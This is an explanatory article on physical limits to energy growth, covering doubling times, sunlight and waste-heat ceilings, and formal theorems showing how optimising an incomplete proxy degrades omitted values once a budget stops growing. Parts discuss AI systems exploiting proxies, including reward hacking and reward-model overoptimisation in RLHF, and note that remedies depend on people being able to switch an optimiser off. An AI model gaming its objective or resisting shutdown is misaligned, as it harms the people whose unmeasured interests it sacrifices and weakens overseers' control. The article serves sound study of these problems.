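# Physical limits to growth and the return of fixed-budget trade-offs

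## Background: exponential growth, physical ceilings and incomplete goals

Physical limits to growth are the ceilings that the laws of nature place on how much energy, matter and computation an economy can use. An economy below these ceilings can grow, and growth lets it have more of almost everything at once. For example, a country whose output rises by 3% in a year can spend more on hospitals without spending less on schools. Once an economy reaches a ceiling, having more of one thing means having less of another.

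Governments, firms and machines mostly pursue goals, such as GDP, profit or clicks, that count only part of what people care about. While total resources grow, the uncounted part can grow too, or at least hold steady. If resources stop growing, pursuing the counted part may start to reduce the rest. Whether and when this happens depends on how exponential growth works, on physical limits, and on how pursuing an incomplete goal affects what it leaves out when the budget is fixed.

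### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Albert Bartlett (1978) pointed out that such a quantity always takes the same time to double. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth rate. At 5% a year it is 14 years, so the quantity is four times its starting size after 28 years and eight times after 42.

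People tend to underestimate where exponential growth leads. In a legend that Bartlett retells, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Filling the board would take roughly 500 times the world's 1976 wheat harvest. Each square needs one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. Roughly the same is true of any steady exponential growth. If energy use had always grown at a constant rate, people would use about as much energy in each doubling time as in all of history before it.

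World energy use has long grown roughly exponentially. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, it rose six-fold over the past 75 years, which is about 2.4% a year. *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics* by the physicist Thomas Murphy, uses 2.3% because that rate gives a factor of ten each century and makes the sums easy. Murphy uses it to illustrate where past growth would lead, without suggesting that it will continue, and notes that growth has been weakening for about fifty years. Recent growth has indeed been slower. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that energy demand rose by 1.3% that year, after 2% in 2024, while the Energy Institute puts growth in 2025 at 1.7%. So 2.3% is close to the long-run average but somewhat above recent growth.

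### How long until a ceiling

Suppose an economy now uses an amount D₀ of energy a year, and its use grows at a rate r, written as a fraction (2.3% is 0.023). After t years its yearly use is

D(t) = D₀ × e^(rt)

where e is the constant 2.718..., the base of natural logarithms. The economy reaches a ceiling C when D₀ × e^(rt) = C. Dividing both sides by D₀ and taking the natural logarithm, written ln, gives

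t = ln(C / D₀) / r

The time to reach a ceiling is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to present use, divided by the growth rate. The doubling time is the case where the ceiling is twice present use. At a growth rate of 0.05 per year, it is ln 2 (0.693) divided by 0.05, or just under 14 years.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts current world energy use at 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, where an exajoule is a billion billion joules. That is an average of 20 terawatts, or about 2,400 watts per person. The ceiling in this example is all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, which the paper puts at about 5.47 million EJ a year.

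- The ceiling is 5,470,000 / 633, or about 8,650 times present use.
- The natural logarithm of 8,650 is 9.07.
- At 2.3% a year, 9.07 / 0.023 gives 394 years.

Counting doublings gives the same result, since a factor of 8,650 is about thirteen doublings of thirty years each, or about 390 years. This also agrees with Murphy's figure of about four centuries. The estimate is generous because it assumes that people could cover every field, forest and ocean with collectors and lose no energy in conversion.

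The time until growth hits a ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling's size, so even a much higher ceiling delays the end of growth relatively little. Suppose someone finds an energy source a thousand times larger than all the sunlight reaching the Earth. At a growth rate of 0.023 per year, this would add only ln 1,000 / 0.023, or about 300 years. Each factor of ten adds about a century, so a million-fold increase would add about 600 years.

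Bartlett illustrates exponential growth in a finite space with bacteria in a bottle. The population starts with one bacterium at 11:00, doubles every minute, and fills the bottle at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is still 97% empty, so the problem would be easy to miss. Finding three more bottles at 11:59, when the first is half full, quadruples the total space but allows only two more doublings, so all four bottles are full at 12:02.

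Agencies disagree about the starting point, but it also has little effect on when energy use would reach a ceiling. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports an IEA total of 655 EJ for 2025, and starting from that figure instead of 633 EJ brings the sunlight ceiling forward by only about eighteen months. The growth rate matters much more than the starting point or the exact height of the ceiling, because halving the rate doubles the time. At 2025's rate of 1.3%, energy use would reach the sunlight ceiling in about 700 years instead of 394.

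### Stocks and flows

The formula above applies to flows, where growth ends once yearly use equals yearly supply. Sunlight is a flow because it arrives at a rate set by nature, and an economy can use it up to that rate for as long as the Sun shines. Fuel is a stock, a limited amount that shrinks with each year's use. The formula also covers waste heat, which nearly all used energy finally becomes, because a planet can radiate only a limited amount of it into space each year.

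A stock needs a slightly different sum, because what counts is everything used up to that time. Adding up exponentially growing use over T years gives (D₀ / r) × (e^(rT) − 1). Setting this equal to the size of the stock, R, and solving for T, Bartlett obtains

T = (1 / r) × ln(rR / D₀ + 1)

which he calls the exponential expiration time. The largest fuel stock on Earth shows what it does. Seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could in principle fuel fusion reactors, and Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing all of it would release 15.8 trillion EJ. At today's rate of use, that would last 25 billion years, longer than the present age of the universe. With use growing by 2.3% a year, the formula gives about 880 years.

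Growth stops in both cases, but an economy that reaches the limit of a flow can keep using the same amount each year indefinitely, while one that exhausts a stock has to fall back on whatever flows it can tap, and its budget shrinks. A society with a shrinking budget faces harder choices about what to give up than one with a steady budget, much as a household does when its income is falling rather than level.

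A mine holds a finite stock of copper, but a recycler with enough energy can recover most of the copper in an old cable. Energy cannot be reused in this way, because waste heat at the temperature of its surroundings can do no further work. This is one reason discussions of ultimate limits usually start with energy, although a shortage of a particular metal could well constrain growth sooner.

### Energy, materials and GDP

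Energy use is measured in joules, material use in tonnes, and gross domestic product (GDP) in money. GDP is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, and its growth figures usually exclude inflation. Physical limits apply directly to energy and material use but not to GDP, because a counselling session or a painting sold at auction can add a lot of value with very little fuel.

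Economists connect the two through energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. When intensity falls, GDP can grow faster than energy use, and the yearly rates simply add, to a good approximation:

growth of GDP = growth of energy use + rate of decline of energy intensity

Murphy estimates that, over the long run, world energy use grows by roughly 2% a year and energy intensity improves by roughly 1%, which together give 3% growth in output. The IEA's figures for 2025 fit the same identity with a different mix, as energy demand grew by 1.3%, intensity improved by nearly 2%, and world GDP rose by 3.1%. Over the 75 years covered by the Energy Institute data, the world economy grew 14-fold (about 3.5% a year) and energy demand grew six-fold (about 2.4% a year), so output per unit of energy slightly more than doubled.

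Growth in value without matching growth in energy or material use is called decoupling. So far it has been partial, because output has grown faster than energy use but energy use has kept rising. If energy use reached a ceiling, GDP could keep growing only as long as energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, kept falling. People who agree on every figure in this section still disagree about how far it could fall.

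### Goals that leave things out

A hypothetical town has ten million euros a year to spend, and it spends four million on roads, four million on schools and two million on parks. The council judges its works director, who controls the budget, only by kilometres of road.

Road length, the quality of schooling and the state of the parks are attributes, measurable aspects of the world that people care about. Kilometres of road is the director's proxy objective, a goal that counts only some of those attributes. Schooling and parks are omitted attributes because the proxy leaves them out. The feasible set is every combination of roads, schooling and parks that the town could achieve with its ten million euros, skills and machinery.

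These terms follow the formal model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which calls the omitted attributes "unmentioned". The model describes the state of the world as L numbers, one for each attribute. The proxy depends on J of them, where J is smaller than L. People's welfare rises with every attribute, and so does a constraint function, which measures how much of the available room a state takes up. States that take up too much room are infeasible. A town with idle workers or wasted money is inside its feasible set and can improve one attribute without lowering the others. Once it reaches the edge, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another, which is a fixed-budget trade-off.

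Growth pushes the edge outward. If the town's revenue grows by 2.3% a year at constant prices, it doubles to twenty million in thirty years. The town could then double its spending on everything. It could also keep spending on schools and parks at six million and put fourteen million into roads, which would make the director look excellent and leave the schools no worse off.

Nothing in the director's goal favours either of these outcomes. Someone who cares only about road length has no reason to give schools new money, and had no reason to leave them their four million. If the schools keep their money, it is because something outside the goal protects them, such as a legal minimum, a teachers' union, parents who vote, or the difficulty of changing a budget quickly. While revenue grows, this protection comes under little pressure, because the road programme can expand every year without cuts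 to the school budget. When revenue stops growing, the pressure increases, because every additional euro for roads has to come from schools or parks.

This is why it matters whether the feasible set is growing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a fixed set and prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The town example suggests that growth could postpone such losses, provided that something prevents resources from being taken from the omitted attributes in the meantime. It does not show whether the losses would resume at a ceiling.

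The question arises for AI partly because AI systems may pursue proxies harder than any works director could. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point to recommendation systems that rank posts by engagement and so contribute to clickbait and polarisation. They warn that better optimisation without better goals would amplify such harms. AI may also speed up growth. Nachtrieb and Smith put the recent growth of AI's electricity demand at about 15% a year, and argue that if total energy use grew at that pace, the time left before each ceiling would shrink from centuries to decades.

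## The view that incomplete goals ruin what they leave out

People tend to neglect work that nobody measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits the foundational result to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that agents shift effort towards measurable tasks. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend less time on music or on helping a shy pupil.

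Some AI researchers make the stronger claim that a powerful optimiser with an incomplete goal would take resources away from whatever the goal omits, not just neglect it, until people were worse off than before the optimiser started. The main support for this claim is a degradation result, a theorem giving conditions under which optimising a proxy objective lowers omitted attributes and eventually total welfare. Most of the recent debate starts from the degradation result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved.

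### The model

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy counts only J of the L attributes, and the constraint function C measures how much room a state of the world s takes up. Their theorems rest on four more exact assumptions.

- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ, the worst value it can take.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0.
- C and welfare, U(s), are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
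- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute that it counts.

In the town with a budget of ten million euros, C would be total spending minus ten million.

The optimiser starts at some feasible state and moves the world through a continuous sequence of feasible states. The proxy must eventually approach the highest value that the feasible set allows, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route, so their results apply to any optimisation method that meets these conditions.

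Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the plain sum of those two, the system ends with each of them at about 7.1, the other two at zero, and welfare at about 14. In the simulation, welfare rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

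### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

By the first theorem, if the optimisation settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that it settled at a state where an omitted attribute, such as schooling, was above its minimum. Because C is strictly increasing, lowering schooling slightly would free some room, which the optimiser could use to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, such as road length. The new state would be feasible and would score higher on the proxy, so the original state could not have been the proxy's maximum.

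This proof does not involve welfare, and the final state is not necessarily bad. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) examines the conditions under which maximising a proxy is harmful, and gives a case where it does no harm. Two goods, x and y, share a budget of x + y ≤ 5, welfare is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and is worth twice as much, however much y people already have. Putting the whole budget into y therefore maximises both the proxy and welfare. Someone who thinks incomplete goals are ruinous needs a reason to expect real cases to differ from this one.

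The theorem also does not establish how quickly the losses occur. It describes the state in which optimisation ends, and Neth points out that inferring the speed of the losses requires further assumptions about how optimisation reaches that state.

### When welfare falls without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their second theorem that, if a condition called compactness holds, then for any welfare level u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings welfare down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. They also prove the converse, that if every incomplete proxy has this effect at every level u, compactness must hold.

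The condition is that, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and welfare of at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. If people keep changing the world in one direction, they must then eventually reach states that are either impossible or worse than u. Neth's harmless example fails this condition because one can keep lowering x and raising y without limit while x + 2y stays at 4, and the resulting states remain possible and equally good.

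The proof considers all feasible states with welfare of at least u. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy value. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state would free room to raise the proxy further, and any state with a higher proxy value must have welfare below u. The optimiser eventually exceeds that maximum, so it ends up with welfare below u. The theorem requires a low enough bound on the omitted attribute because the argument needs room to lower it.

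Compactness is more plausible than its name suggests, because it follows from a form of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra welfare from a small increase in it, divided by the extra room the increase takes up. In the town, the sensitivity of schooling is roughly the welfare that another thousand euros for schools would buy. Compactness holds if three things are true:

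- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as people get more of it, and eventually tends to zero.
- Attributes add to welfare and to cost separately, so the value of one does not depend on the level of another.
- One more unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum.

The first condition is familiar from economics. The hundredth kilometre of road does less good than the tenth, so an optimiser that keeps moving money from schools to roads eventually gives up more than it gains. The second is much more demanding, because it excludes cases where one good makes another more valuable. A library, for example, is worth more in a town where people can read.

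### Two goods and a fixed budget

Neth works through a small example that shows both the strength of the theorem and its limits. There are two goods, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and the feasible states are those where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of a good therefore takes twice as many resources as the last. Welfare is x + y, where y is beauty. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

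The best feasible state gives each good 10 of the 20 units, so x and y are both about 3.32 and welfare is about 6.64. But the proxy is highest when y is zero, which still uses one unit because 2⁰ is 1. The other 19 units go to x, so x and welfare are both about 4.25.

Suppose that the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units. Neth leaves the route open, but an optimiser that spends the unused budget before it cuts anything would pass through these states:

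| State | x | y | Budget used | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 16 | 6.00 |
| Unused budget spent on x | 3.58 | 3.00 | 20 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 20 | 6.00 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 20 | 5.17 |
| y cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 20 | 4.25 |

Welfare rises while there is unused budget and falls once x can grow only by cutting y. Each cut also yields less x than the one before. Giving up the first unit of y adds 0.42 units of x, the next adds 0.17, and the last adds only 0.08. An optimiser that counted both goods would make none of these trades, but one that counts only x makes them all.

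If the world instead starts poorer, at (2, 2), welfare is 4 and only 8 of the 20 units are in use. The optimiser again ends at the corner, where welfare is 4.25, so people end up slightly better off than they started. They are still much worse off than they were partway through, because spending the unused budget on x would have brought them to (4, 2), where welfare is 6.

### Balance in place of compactness

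The example satisfies compactness from either starting point, but the proxy does overall harm from only one of them. From (2, 2), people end up better off because y cannot go below zero. Neth takes this as a first objection to the condition. Welfare is certain to fall below its starting level only if the attributes' lower bounds are low enough. The theorem does not show that they are, and in practice they may not be.

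Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes reasonable views of welfare. If welfare has a lower limit and u is set at that limit, every state has welfare of at least u, so the set in the theorem includes every state that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0. The compactness condition does not include the lower bounds on attributes, so this set extends infinitely toward lower values of every attribute and is not compact.

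Neth shows that proxy optimisation can do harm even when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition fails. In the two-good example, suppose welfare is 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This formula ranks states exactly as x + y does. The optimiser still goes to the same corner, and if it starts at (3, 3), welfare falls from about 0.998 to about 0.986. The condition therefore fails in a case that looks almost the same as one where it holds. The objection matters because some philosophers have independent reasons to reject unbounded welfare, which causes problems for theories of choice under uncertainty.

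Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest welfare has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The idea is that the best available world is fairly well-rounded. A proxy optimum has every omitted attribute at its minimum, so under Minimal Balance it cannot be the best feasible state. It may still be better than the present, as it is when the starting state is (2, 2).

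Actual Balance compares the outcome with the present instead. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes people worse off than they are now. In the example, the best state with no y has welfare of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where welfare is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4. It also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, whereas compactness depends on the numbers attached to the ranking.

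Neth measures the damage in two corresponding ways. The loss compared with the best feasible state is 6.64 minus 4.25, or about 2.4, whatever the starting point. The loss compared with the start is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). The first figure matters when someone is deciding whether to improve measurement. Finding out what people really value and optimising that would be worthwhile if it used up less than 2.4 units of welfare.

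Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion, since it states that losing all of some omitted attribute would leave people worse off than they are. It is useful because it shows that, in a real case, anyone who fears incomplete goals has to name an omitted attribute and argue that nothing else in the feasible set could make up for losing it. This is easier to believe about breathable air than about a town's flower beds.

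### Goals that count everything but weigh it wrongly

Listing every attribute people care about is not enough to avoid the problem, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that rise with every such attribute but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. If the feasible set is bounded, some such proxy takes welfare to a level η or below exactly when welfare is at or below η at some feasible point where no attribute can rise without another falling.

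Neth's corner at (4.25, 0) is on this edge. Maximizing a proxy of 20x + y still leads there, even though the proxy counts both goods. Near the corner, gaining one unit of y means giving up about 1/19 of a unit of x, which lowers the proxy by about 20/19, more than the 1 that y adds. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that manages a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some ways of weighing the two would lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

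Their theorem shows that such proxies exist, but they stress that it does not give the probability of ending up with one. A designer who got the weights roughly right could still do well. In the two-good example, a proxy of 2x + y would lead to about (3.74, 2.74) and welfare of 6.47, close to the maximum. Leaving an attribute out, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, is therefore usually more dangerous than weighting it somewhat wrongly.

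Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, raise a similar worry without relying on a budget. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In their analysis, the agent is safe only if this objective contains enough information about people's real preferences. The amount needed grows with how hard it is to identify one safe outcome and with how many outcomes someone must specify before one turns out to be achievable. For an AI system that maintains software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

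Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They also prove a version for clusters of similar outcomes, but real preferences have much more structure than either version allows. For example, people who have never seen a polluted river can tell they would dislike it. The argument still matters for growth, because their agent does harm by finding extreme outcomes that the objective mistakenly favours, and having more resources would not correct that mistake.

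### Efficiency gains and the fixed constraint

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, by contrast, depends heavily on the budget, and critics have questioned how they represent it. In the online discussion of *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, a 2023 post co-written by Drake Thomas, a commenter objected that the model's assumptions rule out efficiency gains and deals that benefit everyone. The commenter argued that someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason and is miserable all day could sleep in a bed and be better off in every respect, and that two countries on the brink of war could both benefit from negotiating.

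As stated, this is too strong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require only that the starting state is feasible, so it can lie well inside the feasible set. The person on the floor and the two countries are in such states, since they are not using opportunities they already have. In the two-good example, moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is allowed and improves both goods. But in the model, this move uses up room that eventually runs out, so such gains delay the losses without preventing them.

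A narrower version of the objection still holds. Because C is strictly increasing, lowering one attribute always makes room for more of another, but in reality some attributes support each other. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. Both proofs rely on lowering one attribute to raise another, and that step would fail here. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made a related complaint, writing that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that readers could easily overlook this.

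This kind of support protects an omitted attribute only up to the point where more of it stops helping the proxy. The factory owner has no reason to pay for treatment that makes a retired worker more comfortable. The protection also disappears if the owner finds a way to produce without the workers.

The model's optimiser can also adjust each attribute freely within the budget, which real optimisers can rarely do. Many things people care about rise and fall together across the situations that are easy to bring about. A weak recommendation system might raise engagement mainly by finding posts that users are glad to have read, while a stronger one might raise it further by promoting outrage. A proxy that is safe for a weak optimiser could therefore become unsafe as the optimiser improves. Neth accepts that an optimiser's lack of control might prevent the harm but thinks it unwise to count on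 this. Neth also expects the problem to be worse for AI than for people, because developers train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure and may deploy them worldwide.

Economic growth challenges a different assumption, that C never changes. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, describes the model's budget as "a fixed, finite resource" that readers can think of as money. Using idle resources moves the world towards the edge of the feasible set, but a new source of energy or a cheaper way to build schools moves the edge. In Neth's example, this would raise the limit of 20 and let x rise without any cut to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not cover an edge that keeps moving, but they would apply again if physical limits stopped it and their other assumptions held.

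### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to prevent incomplete goals from being disastrous. Both keep the incomplete list and change how the optimiser uses it.

One remedy is to limit the optimiser's impact by requiring it to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy assigns the remaining attributes the same value as people do, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in welfare. In the two-good example, an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and must keep y fixed stops at (3.58, 3), where welfare is 6.58, very close to the best possible.

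Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a system preserve a large set of attributes that nobody has fully listed. Another reviewer of their paper doubted that doing so would be desirable even if it were easy. If a growing tree's height is an omitted attribute, a system that must hold it constant has to keep cutting the tree back. Similarly, in a growing economy, holding schools at today's standard would deny them any share of the growth. A rule that forbade only decreases would avoid this, but someone would still have to know which attributes to protect.

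The other remedy is to update the proxy. A person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the optimiser a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because an optimiser could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person reacts. The safest policy against the worst possible optimiser is therefore to switch it off at once.

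Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient. They explain in the supplement to their paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), that an efficient optimiser may lower omitted attributes as a side effect but does not lower them needlessly, and all the room it frees goes to the attributes in the proxy. The person should then fill the proxy with the most sensitive attributes, those where a little more room currently does the most good. Close to the present state, any gain in such a proxy is also a gain in welfare, because room moves from attributes that matter less at the margin to those that matter more. The person has to choose a new proxy before the world moves too far from that state, so the optimiser must not change things faster than people can respond.

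In Neth's example, the scarcer good is always the more sensitive one. Once the optimiser had reached (3.58, 3), the person would switch the proxy from x to y, and welfare would climb from 6.58 towards 6.64 as the two goods became equal. For cases with more attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies. Each new proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds all the others constant. They prove that this process converges to the best feasible state if welfare and costs are smooth and show diminishing returns in a suitable sense.

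Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. The proxy has to contain different attributes at different times, so people must in principle be able to measure all of them. They must also know each attribute's sensitivity, meaning how it affects true welfare. But people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters. Neth adds that holding the other attributes constant is difficult when nobody can measure them, and that the guarantee relies on compactness, which has the problems already described.

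Some evidence suggests that updating can help without such complete knowledge. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied language models that learn from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. A language model can learn to exploit quirks in these predictions, a form of proxy failure. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model on new feedback, this exploitation tended to decrease from round to round, although some ways of restarting the training often failed to recover from early mistakes. The test was a controlled benchmark where feedback directly concerned the model's answers. Feedback on an economy's effects on soil or friendship would be much slower and harder to interpret.

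Neth prefers a more modest version of updating, called chill optimisation. People build the best proxy they can, let the optimiser run, stop it if things get worse, and try again with a better proxy. They need to know only whether welfare is rising or falling, not how much each attribute contributes. This method gives up any guarantee of reaching the best state, or even of improving on the present one. It also requires an AI system to let people switch it off.

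Neth thinks it can be hard to know even whether welfare is rising or falling. Harm from optimisation may appear only after a delay. If pollution took twenty years to affect people's health, a policy of stopping when health declined would allow twenty years of pollution first. Welfare may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the optimiser is helping.

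## The view that physics ends growth in energy and matter

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to a budget that has stopped growing. Several physicists and philosophers argue that every civilisation's budget of energy and matter must eventually stop growing, or nearly stop. Their argument is about the amount of energy and matter, and whether people could keep getting more value from each joule is a separate question.

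### From solar panels to the Milky Way

The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight and reflects about 30% of it. Land covers about 28% of the globe, and a good solar panel turns about 20% of the light into electricity. Panels on every square metre of land, leaving no open ground for farming, would therefore produce about 6,800 terawatts, some 340 times the 20 terawatts people use today. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use would pass that level in about 250 years from today's use, or in about 275 years if it started from 12 terawatts.

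Murphy extends the same growth much further, starting from 18 terawatts. Energy use would reach about 1,000 terawatts in 2200 and exceed all the sunlight that falls on the Earth in just over 400 years. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts, but energy use would match its full output only nine centuries later, about 1,300 years from the start. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, and energy use would match their combined output after a further 1,100 years, less than 2,500 years from the start.

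Nobody could collect the output of the galaxy's stars within 2,500 years, because light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Murphy argues by contradiction that 2.3% annual growth in energy use must end before then, since continuing it would eventually require something physically impossible. Slower growth only delays the contradiction. At 0.23% a year, energy use would match the galaxy's output in about 24,000 years, still far less time than light needs to cross it.

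The proof gives the latest possible date for the end of growth at a given rate, but doesn't establish when growth will actually end or why. Murphy offers the sequence as an illustration, not a forecast. He expects growth to end much earlier, because few people expect the population to keep rising for centuries and because fossil fuels, which made most past growth possible, will probably stop expanding within decades. Someone who objects that people will never want a galaxy's worth of energy still accepts that growth will end, and disputes only the cause.

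Astronomers often describe these steps with a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A civilisation at level 1 commands roughly the energy available to a planet, one at level 2 the output of a star, and one at level 3 the output of a galaxy. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a common version that also allows fractions:

K = (1/10) × log₁₀(P / 1,000,000 watts)

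where P is the power a civilisation uses. Today's 20 terawatts give a level of about 0.73. Each full level is a ten-billion-fold increase in power, which growth of 2.3% a year would cover in about a thousand years.

### Waste heat

Any energy that fusion or another fuel supplied beyond the sunlight ceiling would still end up as waste heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a surface at temperature T, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

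A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much power as it takes in. The Earth catches sunlight over the area of a disc, πR², but radiates from its whole surface, 4πR². Sunlight arrives at F = 1,360 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects a fraction α of about 0.29. If people also release heat H from fuel, the balance is

F(1 − α)πR² + H = 4πR²σT⁴

Dividing by 4πR²σ and taking the fourth root gives

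T = [(F(1 − α) + H/πR²) / 4σ]^(1/4)

With H at zero, T is about 255 kelvins, or −18°C. Greenhouse gases keep the real surface about 33 degrees warmer, at 15°C. Murphy adds those 33 degrees to the result.

Human waste heat is far too small to matter today. If it grew by 2.3% a year from 20 terawatts, it would warm the planet by about 10 degrees after 300 years. After about 380 years, it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the average temperature would be 63°C. The average would reach the boiling point of water after just over 400 years. Most of the warming would come in the last century because the heat would grow tenfold in that time.

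The equation does not depend on the type of fuel, so a perfect fusion reactor would heat the planet as much as a coal plant delivering the same energy, though without the carbon dioxide. Growth in energy released on the ground therefore reaches the heat limit at about the same time as the sunlight limit, however much fuel there is.

### When a planet stops being habitable

Life would be in trouble long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam, who work in astrobiology, use a similar energy balance to estimate how long a planet like the Earth could stay habitable while its inhabitants' energy use grew exponentially. Their model includes an atmosphere that absorbs part of the outgoing radiation and sends half of it back down. The warming ΔT, as a fraction of the starting temperature T₀, is then

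ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

where Q is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, S is the incoming sunlight and A is the fraction the planet reflects. The strength of the greenhouse effect cancels out.

They consider two warming thresholds. Warming of about 6 degrees might make biodiversity collapse worldwide, according to simulations in which the loss of some species causes the loss of others that depend on them. Warming of about 42 degrees would bring the Earth to around 330 kelvins (57°C). Near that temperature, many climate models show a "moist greenhouse", in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the planet gradually loses its water. The second threshold depends less on which species live on a planet.

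With the Earth's values, the formula gives about 10,400 terawatts for the 6-degree threshold, 520 times present use, and about 88,000 terawatts for the 42-degree threshold. Balbi and Lingam count from 1800, when people used about 0.7 terawatts. At 1% growth a year, energy use would pass the lower threshold after about 970 years and the higher one after about 1,180. They summarize this by saying that such a planet loses habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Real energy use has grown faster, by about 2% a year since 1800, so 1% growth from today's level would reach the lower threshold in about 630 years.

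How much energy use warms the planet depends partly on the source. Coal, uranium and deuterium release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Sunlight warms the planet whether or not anyone uses it, so a solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam show that a perfectly black panel on an average patch of the Earth adds only 0.3 joules of heat for each joule it collects. Switching entirely to such panels would delay either threshold by about 120 years at 1% growth.

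But the supply of sunlight is limited. If black panels covered the whole planet, they would collect 173,000 terawatts, which is level 1.12 on Kardashev's scale, and warm the Earth by about 27 degrees. Collecting more would require mirrors or satellites to bring in extra light, which would heat the planet just as fuel does. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power add little direct heat, but Balbi and Lingam leave open whether these sources could support a society with such growth.

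Balbi and Lingam also estimate that a planet-bound civilisation could reach a Kardashev level of at most about 0.85 to 0.9 before its planet became uninhabitable. This seems inconsistent with their own temperature formula, which implies that level 0.9, or 1,000 terawatts, would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 degrees. The two warming thresholds correspond to levels of about 1.0 and 1.09, which are probably better estimates of the ceiling.

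This simple model cannot give precise dates because it treats the planet as a single point and leaves out changes in clouds, ice and vegetation. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with a published climate simulation of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, their formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. The dates are still fairly robust because they depend on a logarithm. Cutting the waste heat from each unit of energy by a factor of ten would delay them by 230 years at 1% growth, or 100 years at 2.3%.

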